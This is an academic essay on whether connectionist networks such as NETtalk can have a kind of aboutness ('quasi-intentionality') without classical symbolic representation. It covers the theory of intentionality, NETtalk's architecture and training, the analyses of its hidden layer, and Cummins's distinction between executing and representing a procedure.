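# Quasi-intentionality in connectionist systems: whether a network can be about a domain without classically representing it

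## What would it be for a network to be about something?

In philosophy, intentionality is the property of being about something, or directed at something. A belief that the last train has gone is about a train, but the train itself is not about anything. This section asks whether a connectionist system can have this property, and in what form. A connectionist system, or neural network, consists of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength. A training procedure adjusts those strengths using examples until the network can perform a task, without anyone writing the task's rules into it. Some of the network's inner states nevertheless seem to be about the subject matter of the task. "Quasi-intentionality" is one name for this apparent aboutness in a system that has no symbols describing its subject. Whether it is aboutness of any real kind is disputed.

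The running example is NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, trained to turn English letters into phonemes, the elementary sounds of speech. Given the text "a cat", with the "c" in the middle, it correctly outputs /k/. In "cell", the "c" is pronounced /s/ instead. DECtalk, a commercial system of the same period, kept the pronunciations of common and irregular words in a look-up table and applied phonological rules to all other words. An engineer could find out how DECtalk handled "c" by looking for the relevant entry or rule. NETtalk contains 18,629 adjustable numbers, and none of them is a rule about "c". Is anything in NETtalk about the letter "c", or about the sound that "c" takes before an "a"?

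### Two awkward marks of aboutness

Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, trace the word to the Latin *intendo*, to point or aim at. Hopes, fears and perceptions have intentionality as much as intentions in the everyday sense do. The philosopher Franz Brentano revived the medieval term in 1874 and held that intentionality separates the mental from the physical, because every mental state has an object and no physical phenomenon does. If Brentano was right, NETtalk is not about anything, because a network running on a computer is entirely physical. Anyone who thinks that minds are physical too can't give that answer, because they have to accept that some physical things are about others. They then have to explain which ones and why.

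Two features of aboutness make this hard. The first is that the object need not exist. Sitting next to someone requires that the person be there, but people have believed in Poseidon, and a belief can be about phlogiston although there is no such substance. Believing in Poseidon is also a different state of mind from believing in Santa Claus, although neither exists. Dennett and Haugeland deny that such states are really about ideas in the person's head, because someone who wants a two-ton diamond already has the idea of one and wants something else. Brentano eventually doubted that aboutness was a relation in the ordinary sense, and in a 1911 passage reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, he suggested the word "quasi-relational". This matters for NETtalk because the object in question, the correspondence between "c" and /k/ in certain words, is not a thing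 in a place, so no state of the network could come into physical contact with it. A theory that explains aboutness only through such contact therefore cannot explain how NETtalk could be about that correspondence.

The other feature is that a state with intentionality can be wrong. Someone can shout "fire" when nothing is burning, but smoke cannot be false in this way, because it means fire in the sense that there is no smoke without it. Philosophers say that a state misrepresents when its content is false of its object, and many of them hold that a state that could not misrepresent anything does not represent anything. If a network that pronounces text gave "have" the vowel of "gave", any listener would call that a mistake, but the arithmetic inside the network would have run just as it does for a correct word. Something has to make the result an error and not merely a different number,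 and it is not obvious that this lies in the network.

### Vehicles, contents and borrowed meaning

To talk about error, we need to distinguish a vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the physical or computational item, such as a line of ink or a pattern of activation. The content is what the item represents as being so, and its correctness condition is what must be the case for that content to be right. The vehicle is what has causes and effects. The ink of a sentence about Napoleon has a mass and a colour, but the sentence's content has neither. A network's candidate vehicles are easy to find, because anyone with access to the program can print out the activity of every unit. The printout does not settle whether those activities carry content, or what that content is.

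Identifying a state's object does not settle its content either. Dennett and Haugeland imagine someone who hopes that Jones will marry his sister, unaware that Jones is the Mad Strangler. This person does not, in the obvious sense, hope that the Mad Strangler will marry her. Similarly, a state of NETtalk might concern the "c" of "cat" as a letter, as a letter with an "a" after it, or as something to pronounce /k/. These three contents have the same object, so an account of the network's aboutness would have to choose among them or explain why no choice is needed.

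Aboutness can be derived or original. An encyclopedia is about thousands of subjects only because people wrote it and consult it, so its intentionality is derived. Original intentionality is aboutness that a thing has by itself, and on the traditional view only minds have it. Dennett and Haugeland extend the example, first to a computer that contains the encyclopedia and answers typed questions, which is still a tool, and then to a chess computer with the goal of winning. Some of the chess computer's states are about positions on the board, but on the traditional view their meaning still comes from people.

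The article's most detailed example is a soft-drink machine built to accept US quarters. A quarter puts it into a certain inner state, and so does a good enough slug. Accepting the slug is an error because the designers and owners want quarters, not because of anything inside the machine, which works the same way in both cases. If the machine is then moved to Panama, where the quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 were struck from the same stock as US quarters, the same inner state may count as correct for quarter-balboas and mistaken for US quarters. According to the article, when this change happens depends on whether someone in Panama selected the machine for its ability to detect quarter-balboas. If the machine arrived by accident, its acceptance of a quarter-balboa would at first mean nothing.

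People built both NETtalk and the drinks machine for their own purposes, but NETtalk's inner states came from training rather than design. How much that difference matters depends partly on whether original intentionality exists at all, which Searle affirms and Dennett denies.

### How a network works

The one property of a unit that changes from moment to moment is its activation, a number that in NETtalk lies between 0 and 1. Units come in layers. Input units take their values from outside, in this case from the letters of a text, and output units hold the result. Hidden units lie between them and have no direct contact with the outside. Every connection has a weight. Activity in the sending unit raises activity in the receiving unit if the weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative.

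To find the activation of unit *i*, multiply the activation *s* of each unit *j* that feeds it by the weight on the connection, and add up the results:

$$E_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, s_j$$

Then squeeze the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-E_i)}$$

A large negative total gives a value near 0, a total of zero gives 0.5, and a large positive total gives a value near 1. Each unit also has a threshold, which Sejnowski and Rosenberg treated as one more weight, on a connection from a special unit whose activation is always 1.

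This example of the arithmetic uses invented weights. Suppose a hidden unit has a weight of 2.0 from the input unit that is on when the middle letter is "c", 1.2 from the one for "a" as the next letter, and −3.0 from the one for "e" as the next letter. Its threshold weight is −1.0. For the "ca" of "cat", the total is 2.0 + 1.2 − 1.0 = 2.2, which gives an activation of about 0.90. For the "ce" of "cell", the total is 2.0 − 3.0 − 1.0 = −2.0, which gives an activation of about 0.12. The unit is highly active where "c" has the sound /k/ and nearly inactive where it has the sound /s/. It would be natural to label the unit "hard c" on a diagram, although it contains only four weights and a sum.

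Real hidden units are seldom so tidy. Sejnowski and Rosenberg report that in NETtalk many units share the memory for pronunciations, and that no single unit is essential. The better candidate for a vehicle is therefore the activity of the whole hidden layer at one moment, which for NETtalk is a list of 80 numbers. This list, called an activation vector, is a point in a state space with one dimension for each hidden unit, so we can measure how near one pattern lies to another. If such a pattern carries a content, and each unit in it also takes part in other patterns, the representation is distributed.

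NETtalk learned its weights through training, starting from random values between −0.3 and 0.3. For each letter, the program compared the output with the correct phoneme, taken from a transcription, and measured the error as the sum of the squared differences over the output units. Back-propagation then calculated how the error depended on each weight and shifted the weight slightly in the direction that would reduce it. For example, if an output unit has an activation of 0.4 where the correct value is 1, the procedure raises the weights on its connections from active units, with larger increases for more active units. This error doesn't change the weights on its connections from silent units. Hidden units have no correct values, so the procedure assigns each of them a share of the error according to the weights that connect it to the output layer. The people who trained NETtalk therefore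 specified which sounds it should produce, but not what any hidden unit should stand for.

Present-day language models are networks in the same sense. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes the same weighted sums and gradual adjustment, with predicting the next piece of text as the main task. The old question can also be asked about these models. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein) surveys informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories of representation to decide whether they have inner representations.

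### Classical representation

*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) states clearly what networks like NETtalk lack. It defines a classical model of the mind by two claims. The first is that mental representations have a combinatorial syntax and semantics. Some representations are simple and others are made of further representations, and the content of a complex one depends on the contents and arrangement of its parts. The symbol "Mary" is literally a part of the symbol "John loves Mary", and swapping the two names changes the meaning but not the parts. The second claim is that mental processes operate on this structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn describe a machine that writes an expression of the form *P* whenever one of the form *P&Q* appears on its tape, however long and complicated *P* and *Q* are.

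A network can make the same step from "A&B" to "A" if activity in a node labeled "A&B" excites another node labeled "A". Unlike in the classical case, the first node does not contain the second; it only causes activity in it. Erasing the labels from the diagram would not change the states the network goes through, whereas changing the symbols on the classical machine's tape changes what the machine does. The "hard c" beside the hidden unit above is also such a label. It may describe the unit correctly, but some fact other than the label has to make that description true.

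Fodor and Pylyshyn deny that distributed patterns supply the missing structure. A pattern over 80 units has parts, but they argue that a part is a constituent only if it has its own content and contributes that content to the whole. It is also not enough for each unit to have a meaning. If the belief that John loves Mary is a set of three active features, *John-as-agent*, *loves* and *Mary-as-patient*, then adding the belief that Bill hates Sally produces a set of six. The same six features would be active for the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. One could add a special feature for every combination of person, role and deed, but then the number of basic features would grow until it rivalled the number of sentences in a language.

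This objection is serious for a network meant to model reasoning, but it has much less force against NETtalk. NETtalk's output units stand for features of articulation, such as voicing, and a single speech sound is a bundle of these features. Choosing /k/ for a "c" does not depend on who does what to whom.

Fodor and Pylyshyn place connectionists among those who believe in representations, and say that both camps are "Representational Realists". They deny that connectionist states have combinatorial structure, so calling a network non-classical does not imply that it represents nothing. They also deny that explicit rules divide the camps, since a classical system may behave in a regular way without containing a statement of the regularity. The absence of a rule about "c" therefore does not by itself show that NETtalk is non-classical. NETtalk is non-classical because its states have no constituents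 on which its processes operate. This is a fact about NETtalk and not about networks in general, since Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that one could build a classical machine out of connectionist units.

Their concession leaves much unexplained, however. They adopt the contents that connectionists assign to nodes and ask how those contents combine. NETtalk raises the separate problem of what gives a node its content.

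### The word "quasi-intentionality"

The term "quasi-intentionality" has no settled meaning. Sarosiek (2025), in *From simple rules to quasi intentionality*, applies it to ant colonies that build barriers of pine needles without any ant having a plan of the whole. Sarosiek uses it as a "working analytical category" for purposive organisation in a whole system, with anticipation, adaptation and retention as its signs. This usage emphasises purpose more than aboutness. Verhaegh (2009), in *Pre-Determinant Cognition in Neural Networks*, discusses a concept closer to the subject of this report, "pre-determinant intentionality". Verhaegh ascribes it to the selection of a network's weights, which on this Kantian account need not amount to a definite judgment about the world but can lead to one. Verhaegh also warns that a theory of what networks can represent is not automatically a theory of how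 their states are about things.

More recently, the philosopher David Chalmers used the prefix in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, which describes language models as "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. According to Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Chalmers defines quasi-belief the way interpretivists define belief, so that, roughly, a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer. Chalmers only stipulates this definition and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs.

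In this report, quasi-intentionality means directedness toward a domain that a system's states show through their role in a task, without classical representation. This definition leaves open whether such directedness is real aboutness. The reference to inner states matters because a look-up table and a trained network could give the same pronunciations for the same words, and an interpreter who saw only the outputs would have to treat them alike.

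### Four grades

People may mean different things when they say that a state is "about" pronunciation. The weakest is mere correlation. The height of the mercury in a thermometer varies by law with the temperature, so on the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory it carries information about the temperature. If air pressure varies by law with temperature, the mercury carries information about pressure too, and the correlation doesn't single out either one as what the mercury is about. Mere correlation also leaves no room for error, just as smoke can't misrepresent fire. Researchers can often decode some feature of the input from a network's activations, but as Millière and Buckner point out, this alone does not show that the network relies on that feature for its output.

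Directedness through function is a stricter condition, requiring a state to have a job that concerns a particular domain. Failure is now possible, since the state can do its job badly. But having a job is not enough for aboutness, since a heart has the job of pumping blood and is not about blood or anything else. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, whose theory of content rests on biological function, accordingly treats function as necessary but not sufficient for aboutness. In NETtalk, the relevant job would be to help produce the right sound for a letter in its context.

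A state with content but no symbolic structure goes a step further, because it has a correctness condition. It represents something as being so, and may be false, although it has no constituents that the system could take apart and recombine. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Mental Representation* mentions states of the early visual cortex as common examples of content that does not have the form of a thought. Most of the difficulty lies in the step from function to content. Tyler Burge has objected that failure to perform a function is a practical failure, which is different from falsehood. If a hidden pattern leads a network to pronounce "have" with the wrong vowel, the pattern has failed to perform its function, but to show that it was also false, one would have to find a content in it that the facts of English contradict.

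Classical representation, the most demanding grade, requires states with constituents and processes that respond to those constituents. A classical state about the "c" in "cat" would have separable parts for the letter, its neighbours and its sound, and the system could reuse those parts in other combinations.

The grades are not strictly ordered. A theorist who derives content from similarities among a network's states may attribute content to the network while giving little weight to function. Quasi-intentionality, as defined above, requires directedness and excludes classical structure. The definition leaves open whether it ever includes content, and the answer for NETtalk depends on what its hidden units came to do.

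## What did NETtalk learn about English pronunciation?

NETtalk turned letters into symbols for phonemes. To hear the result, Sejnowski and Rosenberg sent those symbols to DECtalk's speech synthesiser, bypassing the part of DECtalk that works out pronunciations. NETtalk therefore had to learn only the step from spelling to phonemes. If any of its states are about pronunciation, they arose as it was trained to perform that step.

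### From seven letters to one phoneme

NETtalk receives text through a window seven characters wide and outputs a phoneme for the letter in the middle. When the "c" of "a cat" is in the middle, the window holds a space, "a", a space, "c", "a", "t" and another space. Each position has its own group of 29 input units, 26 for the letters of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries, for a total of 203. Only one unit in each group is on, so a hidden unit's total input is the sum of seven weights and a threshold. In this code, "c" differs from "k" exactly as much as it differs from "a", so the input does not indicate which letters are alike.

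The 80 hidden units feed 26 output units. Five of these stand for stress and syllable boundaries. The other 21 stand for articulatory features, which mostly describe how the mouth makes a sound. Six give the position in the mouth, eight give the type of sound (such as stop, nasal or voiced), three give the height of a vowel, and four mark pauses and silences. The sound /k/ is an unvoiced stop made at the velum, the soft palate at the back of the mouth, so the correct output for it has "velar" and "stop" on and "voiced" off. The /s/ of "cell" is a fricative made just behind the teeth, so its code has the units for "fricative" and for that position on instead.

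The outputs seldom match any code exactly, so the program treats them and the codes as vectors and picks the phoneme whose code makes the smallest angle with the outputs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the outputs for the "c" of "cat" are 0.8 for "velar", 0.9 for "stop", 0.2 for "voiced", 0.3 for "alveolar" and 0 for everything else. The angle is about 17 degrees to the code for /k/, 29 degrees to the code for /g/ and 48 degrees to the code for /t/, so the program picks /k/. No unit in NETtalk stands for /k/, and the phoneme is chosen outside the network, by a comparison that Sejnowski and Rosenberg wrote.

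Every input unit connects to every hidden unit, and every hidden unit connects to every output unit. That gives 203 × 80 = 16,240 connections from input to hidden units and 80 × 26 = 2,080 from hidden to output units, for a total of 18,320. Adding one threshold for each of the 309 units gives the published total of 18,629 weights. The 203 input thresholds have no effect because the text fixes the input units' values, so training could change the network's output only through the other 18,426 weights.

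NETtalk works one letter at a time, but in English two letters often spell one sound, and some letters are silent. Sejnowski and Rosenberg therefore aligned each word with its transcription beforehand, by hand or by program, and inserted a "continuation" symbol wherever a letter added no sound of its own. "Phone" became /f-on-/, where the hyphens stand for the "h" and the silent "e". They also invented compound symbols for letters that stand for two sounds, such as the "x" in "excess". The network's narrow window is another limitation. "Read" has two pronunciations, depending on its grammatical role, and a network given only the word cannot determine which is right.

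### How the error reached the hidden units

If $s_i^*$ is the correct value of output unit *i* and $s_i$ its actual value, the squared error for one letter is

$$\text{Error} = \sum_{i=1}^{26} (s_i^* - s_i)^2$$

Back-propagation turns this into a correction for each unit. For an output unit, the correction is its shortfall multiplied by the slope of the squashing function at that point:

$$\delta_i = (s_i^* - s_i)\, s_i (1 - s_i)$$

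For a hidden unit *j*, the correction is the weighted sum of the output units' corrections, again multiplied by the slope:

$$\delta_j = s_j (1 - s_j) \sum_i w_{ij}\, \delta_i$$

Each weight then changes in proportion to the correction of the receiving unit multiplied by the activation of the sending unit.

If the network reads the "c" of "cat" again and gives "velar" 0.6 instead of 1 and "alveolar" 0.5 instead of 0, with all the other outputs right, the error is 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41. The corrections are 0.096 for "velar" and −0.125 for "alveolar". A hidden unit with an activation of 0.9, a weight of 1.0 to "velar" and a weight of −0.8 to "alveolar" then has a correction of 0.9 × 0.1 × (0.096 + 0.100), or about 0.018. Because this is positive, the procedure slightly raises the weights from the seven input units that are on, and the hidden unit will be a little more active the next time this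 window appears. The unit was already pushing the outputs towards /k/, and training makes it respond more strongly to the letters that should produce /k/.

The program smoothed these changes over recent letters and applied them after each word. It ignored any output within 0.1 of its correct value, so that the network would not keep training on outputs that were already close enough. Nothing in the procedure refers to English, and Sejnowski and Rosenberg point out that they could have trained the same network on any language with the same letters and phonemes.

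### How well it did

NETtalk's first training text was a transcription of 1,024 words of informal speech by a first-grader. After 50 passes through it, the network gave the correct phoneme for 95% of the letters. It learned to separate vowels from consonants early, but at first it used one vowel for all vowels and one consonant for all consonants, so its output sounded like babbling. Then it learned the boundaries between words and produced something like invented words. By the tenth pass, a listener could understand it. Its remaining mistakes were mostly confusions of similar sounds, such as the "th" in "thesis" and the "th" in "these", which differ only in voicing. On the next 439 words from the same child, it scored 78% without further training.

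The second source was a pocket dictionary of 20,012 words. Sejnowski and Rosenberg began with the 1,000 most common words, which are also among the most irregular, and varied the number of hidden units.

| Hidden units | Training | Tested on | Phonemes correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 common words | The same words | 82% |
| 120 | 1,000 common words | The same words | 98% |
| 120 | 1,000 common words | Whole dictionary | 77% |
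| 120 | The same, then one pass through the dictionary | Whole dictionary | 85% |
| 120 | The same, then five passes through the dictionary | Whole dictionary | 90% |
| Two layers of 80 | 1,000 common words | Whole dictionary | 80% |
| Two layers of 80 | The same, then eleven passes through the dictionary | Whole dictionary | 91% |

A high score by itself is weak evidence about the hidden layer, because a network with no hidden units, and so no inner states to be about anything, still got 82% of the letters right. In such a network, each letter in the window pushes the outputs in a fixed direction, whatever the other letters are. An "e" in the fifth position makes the same contribution after a "c" as after a "b". Hidden units allow the network to respond to combinations of letters, and the increase from 82% to 98% measures how much this improved accuracy on these words.

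The figure of 77% is the best evidence in the table that the network had learned more than its 1,000 training words, because those words make up only a twentieth of the dictionary. The scores of 85% and 90% are harder to interpret, because by then the network was training on the words used to test it. Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, ran a cleaner test on a version trained on 16,000 dictionary words. On 1,000 new words, this version got 90% of the phonemes right but only 49% of whole words. These two scores are consistent, because if each letter independently had a 90% chance of being right, a seven-letter word would be entirely right 48% of the time.

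NETtalk learned both regular pronunciations and exceptions. It learned the soft "c" of "cell" more slowly than the hard "c" of "cat", which was about twice as common in the training words, but eventually got the soft "c" right every time. Rosenberg reports that it also learned to pronounce the "f" of "of" as /v/, although "f" has that sound in no other word. NETtalk uses one set of weights for both cases, whereas DECtalk would store "of" in its table and handle "c" by rule.

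NETtalk was too small to have memorised the whole dictionary as a look-up table. Sejnowski and Rosenberg estimated that four bits are enough to specify each weight, so the standard network with 80 hidden units holds about 80,000 bits, while the dictionary with its pronunciations takes nearly 2,000,000. The argument is weaker for the network whose hidden units they later analysed, because it had trained only on the 1,000 common words. At the dictionary's rate of about 100 bits a word, those would need at most 100,000 bits, which is not much more than the network could hold. For that network, the evidence against memorising has to come from its performance on new words.

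### Damage and relearning

The estimate of four bits came from an experiment in which Sejnowski and Rosenberg added a random amount to every weight of a trained network. Amounts between −0.5 and 0.5 had little effect, although the average size of the weights was only about 0.8. Larger amounts lowered the score gradually. They then damaged a network with amounts between −1.2 and 1.2 and retrained it on the same text. It improved much faster than the original network had from the same score. According to their chapter in *Perspectives in Memory Research* (1988), the network recovered quickly during the first pass, then improved more slowly, much as it had in the later stages of the original training.

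Deleting the entry for "have" from a look-up table removes "have" and nothing else. NETtalk has no such entry to delete, because its knowledge of "have" lies in weights that also serve "gave" and "cat". The test directly supports Sejnowski and Rosenberg's view that no single connection is essential. It supports their similar view of units less directly, because it changed all the weights slightly and did not remove any unit.

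Sharing weights also affected how the network learned new material. Rosenberg and Sejnowski trained a version with a five-letter window on random six-letter strings, each paired with random phonemes. The network did better on a string immediately afterwards if it had been presented several times in a row, but better after 64 further words if the presentations had been scattered among ordinary words. People show the same pattern. The network produced it without a separate short-term memory, because learning a new pairing changes the same weights that store the old ones.

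### What the hidden layer looked like

Sejnowski and Rosenberg analysed a standard network that had reached 95% on the 1,000 common words. For any given window, about a fifth of the hidden units were highly active and most of the others were nearly silent. A few units were easy to describe, such as one that responded only to vowels, but most were involved in several regularities. Some were highly active only for certain letters, some only for certain sounds, and some only for certain letter-sound pairs.

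To find an overall pattern, they sorted the cases by letter-to-sound correspondence. The "c" in "cat" and the "c" in "cow" both belong to the correspondence of "c" with /k/, while the "c" in "cell" belongs to "c" with /s/. For each of the 79 correspondences, they averaged the activity of each hidden unit over all the cases in the training words. This gave 79 vectors of 80 numbers each. Each vector shows the hidden layer's typical activity for one correspondence, such as "c" with /k/.

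They then arranged the vectors in a tree by hierarchical clustering. Each vector starts as its own group, and the procedure repeatedly joins the two closest groups until only one remains. The distance between two groups is the largest distance between a member of one and a member of the other. Correspondences that produce similar activity join early, near the tips of the tree, and very different ones join only near the root.

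The last two groups to join were the vowels and the consonants, with no correspondence on the wrong side. The vowels were grouped mainly by letter, so the different sounds of "a" lay together, as did those of "e", "i", "o" and "u". The consonants followed a mixed pattern that depended more on sound. Churchland and Sejnowski (1990), in *Neural Representation and Neural Computation*, give the example of /p/ and /b/, two stops made with the lips, which lay very close together, as did all the correspondences that end in /k/. Three networks with different random starting weights ended up with completely different weights but nearly the same tree.

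The averaging limits what one can conclude from the tree, because the network never computes an average "c with /k/". It computes one pattern for the "c" of "cat" and another for the "c" of "cow", and the tree does not show how much these differ. Sejnowski and Rosenberg also chose the 79 categories before looking at the distances. They offered the analysis as a test of whether letter-to-sound correspondences were the main principle of organisation, but a tree built from correspondences will have correspondences at its tips whatever the network is doing. The tree shows which correspondences resemble each other, but it cannot show that the hidden layer sorts its cases into these 79 categories rather than others.

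### Found by the network or put in by hand?

Churchland and Sejnowski say that the network itself found the organisation of its hidden layer and that in a sense it "programs" itself. They also grant that the input and output layers had an organisation imposed on them. People had already separated and identified the letters that the network received. They also supplied transcriptions that treated every /k/ as the same sound and were aligned letter by letter with the spelling, an output code that described each sound by its articulation, and the program that made the final choice of phoneme. Training set the weights, and so determined what the hidden units do and how the network uses context.

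Verschure, in *Connectionist explanation*, argues that people supplied the separation of vowels from consonants. Sejnowski and Rosenberg had listed their phoneme codes in alphabetical order. Verschure sorted the same codes into vowels and consonants and counted which features each group used. Only 8 of the 24 features appeared in both groups, and each of those appeared almost entirely in one. "Voiced", for example, occurred in the codes of 21 consonants and one vowel. The target outputs already distinguished vowels from consonants, so it was no surprise that the hidden units learned to do so. Verschure explains the agreement among the three networks in the same way, since all of them had to reproduce the same target outputs. On this view, NETtalk "compiles" a symbolic description that its designers had written, and the designers' categories are mistaken for categories the network found itself.

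The count exaggerates how separate the codes are. In the 1987 version of the code, vowels and consonants share the six units for position in the mouth, but under different names. The unit called "palatal" for the "r" of "red" is the same unit as "central" for the first vowel of "about", but Verschure counts these as two features. The conclusion still holds, because every vowel in that code has at least one of the three height units on and no consonant does. A network that reproduced the targets would have to treat the two groups differently at its outputs. Verschure's one exception, a symbol for a sound in "logic", may not be an exception. Verschure takes the sound to be the "c", but the symbol's features are "high" and "front", which fit the "i".

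Verschure also objects to Sejnowski and Rosenberg's statement that NETtalk began without considerable innate knowledge. In the printed sentence, the network starts out "without considerable 'innate' knowledge" in the form of representations that the experimenters chose, "but with no knowledge specific for English". The "but" makes sense only if "without" is a misprint for "with". If it is, Sejnowski and Rosenberg had already conceded that the representations carried knowledge, and denied only that it was specific to English.

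A better reply comes from an experiment Rosenberg had already done with a version of NETtalk that had no articulatory features. Each phoneme had its own output unit, so /p/ was no more like /b/ than like the vowel of "bet". Rosenberg averaged the hidden activity for each of 48 phonemes, correlated each pair of averages, and clustered the results. Vowels and consonants again formed the two main groups, with two sounds out of place, one of them the compound of a glide and a vowel that begins "one". The articulatory code therefore cannot be what causes the separation, because a network without it separates vowels from consonants nearly as well.

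English spelling is an obvious source of the separation between vowels and consonants, since vowel letters mostly stand for vowel sounds and consonant letters for consonants. Rosenberg found that spelling also accounts for much of the order within the vowels. In his network they lay roughly as they do on a phonetician's chart, with front vowels apart from back ones and high vowels apart from low ones, though the network's codes included nothing about the tongue. He then counted how often each of ten vowels goes with each letter in the dictionary, and found that vowels close together in the mouth tend to share letters. The vowels of "boot" and "book", for example, both go mainly with "o" and "u". To Rosenberg's knowledge, nobody had described this regularity before.

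He also compared how well the hidden activity and the spelling counts recover the phonetician's chart. Predictions from the hidden activity had a correlation of 0.96 with the true values for both place in the mouth and height. Predictions from the spelling counts reached 0.95 for place but only 0.79 for height, and he suggests that height may depend on several letters together. If so, the hidden layer would have extracted information that no single letter provides. The evidence for this is weak, because each comparison fitted three or four predictors to only ten vowels, which easily produces high correlations, and the 0.79 was not statistically significant.

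Rosenberg's result refutes the claim that the designers' phonetic features produced the division into vowels and consonants. Verschure can still make the broader claim that the regularity was in the training pairs before training began, but that is true of anything a network learns correctly from examples. The question of aboutness depends partly on whether the hidden patterns follow a scheme that the designers wrote into the outputs or a fact about how English spells its sounds. Rosenberg's result suggests the second, although people still supplied the transcriptions that made that fact available.

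Verschure also draws on a network that Gorman and Sejnowski trained to tell the sonar echoes of metal cylinders from those of rocks. Its inputs were the frequencies in an echo rather than symbols chosen by a designer. It classified echoes with 99.8% accuracy, but its 24 hidden units did not divide neatly into nameable features. Verschure concludes that tidy categories appear inside a network only if someone has first described the task in symbols. This comparison is weak evidence because NETtalk and the sonar network differ in so many other ways. The networks in *Learning the hidden structure of speech*, which received speech rather than spelling, developed some units that correspond to vowels and consonants and others that match no standard category. A network's internal state may also be about something even if it is hard to name.

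Rosenberg's tree raises a difficulty for reading the content of hidden states from their arrangement. Like the 1987 tree, it separated vowels from consonants, but it grouped the sounds within each class differently. In the 1987 tree, vowels grouped by letter and consonants more by sound. In Rosenberg's, vowels grouped by how the mouth makes them and consonants by their usual letter, so that the sounds often spelled with "t" lay together. He had changed the output code, but he had also used more training words, a different measure of similarity, and averages for phonemes instead of letter-to-sound correspondences. Any of these changes might be responsible.

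### What a hidden pattern might be about

When the "c" of "cat" is in the middle of the window, the pattern over the 80 hidden units might be about the letter "c", since the network receives letters and the vowels in the 1987 tree were grouped by letter. Or it might be about the sound /k/, which is what the training rewarded and what brought "c" and "k" together in the same tree. It might also be about the letter-to-sound correspondence, the fact that this "c" has the sound /k/, rather than the letter or the sound alone. Finally, it might be about an articulation, the closing of the mouth at the soft palate, because the output units it drives stand for "velar" and "stop".

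Comparing words can help show whether a pattern follows the letter, the sound or the correspondence between them. The "c" of "cat" has the same sound as the "k" of "kit" and the same letter as the "c" of "cell". A pattern that stayed the same in "kit" but changed in "cell" would follow the sound, and one that changed in "kit" but stayed the same in "cell" would follow the letter. A pattern that changed in both could follow the correspondence, but it could also carry the letter and the sound side by side. No pair of words can separate the sound from the articulation, because NETtalk gives each phoneme a fixed articulatory code and the two always change together.

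## Can a network know a domain without representing what it knows?

NETtalk's hidden pattern for the "c" of "cat" may not stand for anything. Every proposal that it is about the letter, the sound or the correspondence between them is based on the assumption that it does. People ride bicycles without consulting an inner statement of how to balance, and NETtalk might similarly pronounce "cat" with nothing inside it that stands for pronunciation.

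### A cook without a recipe

In a 1983 book on psychological explanation, Robert Cummins distinguished executing a procedure from representing it. His example, quoted in de Sousa's *Does the Eye Know Calculus?* (1991), is a cook who executes a recipe that exists neither in the cook's head nor anywhere else. An observer could work out the recipe by watching, and it would correctly explain how the cook makes the dish, but the cook does not consult it. Saying that the cook "has" this recipe means only that the cook's organisation leads through those steps. De Sousa places such cases between a falling stone, which conforms to the law of gravity without knowing it, and a cook who follows a memorised recipe.

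Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, applies the distinction between representing an instruction and merely executing it to a chess program. Dennett had reported a programmer's complaint that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early", although nothing in the program had that content. Cummins supposes that the program does contain an instruction to bring the queen out early. He argues that the program would still only execute this instruction, without representing it, much as a rubber band "executes" the rule that it should stretch if someone pulls it. The program does represent the positions of the pieces, because it builds a record of the board and uses that record to choose moves. Cummins therefore denies that the program believes or knows that the queen should come out early. To believe or know this, it would need a representation with that content that it could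 use as a premise in reasoning and revise in light of evidence.

Cummins answers the objection that the instruction is written in a file on the computer's disk by saying that the chess program does not read this file. The interpreter that runs the program reads it, and if an engineer built the program directly into circuits, there would be no file at all. The same reasoning applies to NETtalk's weights. Sejnowski and Rosenberg ran the network as a simulation, so its weights were stored as numbers in a computer's memory, but the simulator looked them up, not the network. In a NETtalk made of wires, a weight could be an electrical resistance. Steiner makes the general point in *Mental Explicitness* that representations in a system are not necessarily representations for the system.

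The weights therefore fall on the side of execution, but it is less clear what they execute. The chess program's instruction has a definite content because a programmer wrote it, whereas nobody wrote NETtalk's weights. Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, raises this difficulty for a network of Paul Smolensky's that follows Ohm's law, which relates voltage, current and resistance, without containing a statement of it. Such a network may follow the law only roughly, in which case a messier rule describes exactly what it does. Chandler suggests that we mention Ohm's law because the network's function is to give answers that agree with it. NETtalk also gets some sounds wrong, and the only exact description of its procedure is a long list of sums. If we say that it follows the rule that "c" is soft before "e", we are relying partly on what its makers trained it to do.

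Cummins also describes information that a system depends on but does not contain in any one place. A program that looks for faults in a circuit may check the capacitors only after the power supply has passed its test. When it checks them, it "has" the information that the power supply works, without recording it. NETtalk similarly has no unit that marks the fourth letter in the window as the one to pronounce. The program that feeds it text always puts that letter in the fourth position, and training has adjusted the weights accordingly.

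Cummins also gives the example of directions to a house. "Two lefts, a right" may lead to the correct door without saying where the house is, because the information depends as much on the layout of the streets as on the directions. NETtalk's outputs depend on their surroundings in the same way. Its "velar" unit contributes to a sound made at the soft palate only because DECtalk's synthesiser turns the chosen symbol into that sound. If someone rearranged the synthesiser's sounds, the same weights would produce nonsense.

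### What lasts and what passes

The claim that a trained network's weights embody knowledge of a domain without containing explicit statements of it is easily confused with the claim that its temporary activations stand for things. NETtalk's weights are the same whether it is processing "cat" or "cell", so no weight could stand for the particular "c" in the input window. Its hidden activations could, because they change with every letter.

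Neither claim implies the other. Before training, NETtalk's input unit for "c" already stood for that letter because Sejnowski and Rosenberg had assigned it that role, but the weights were random and embodied nothing about English. Conversely, a network might have useful weights but no inner activity that could stand for anything. Weights and representations can still be connected, since NETtalk's first layer of weights produces its hidden patterns. Similarly, Cummins remarks that a chess program represents the board only because it executes instructions that make it do so.

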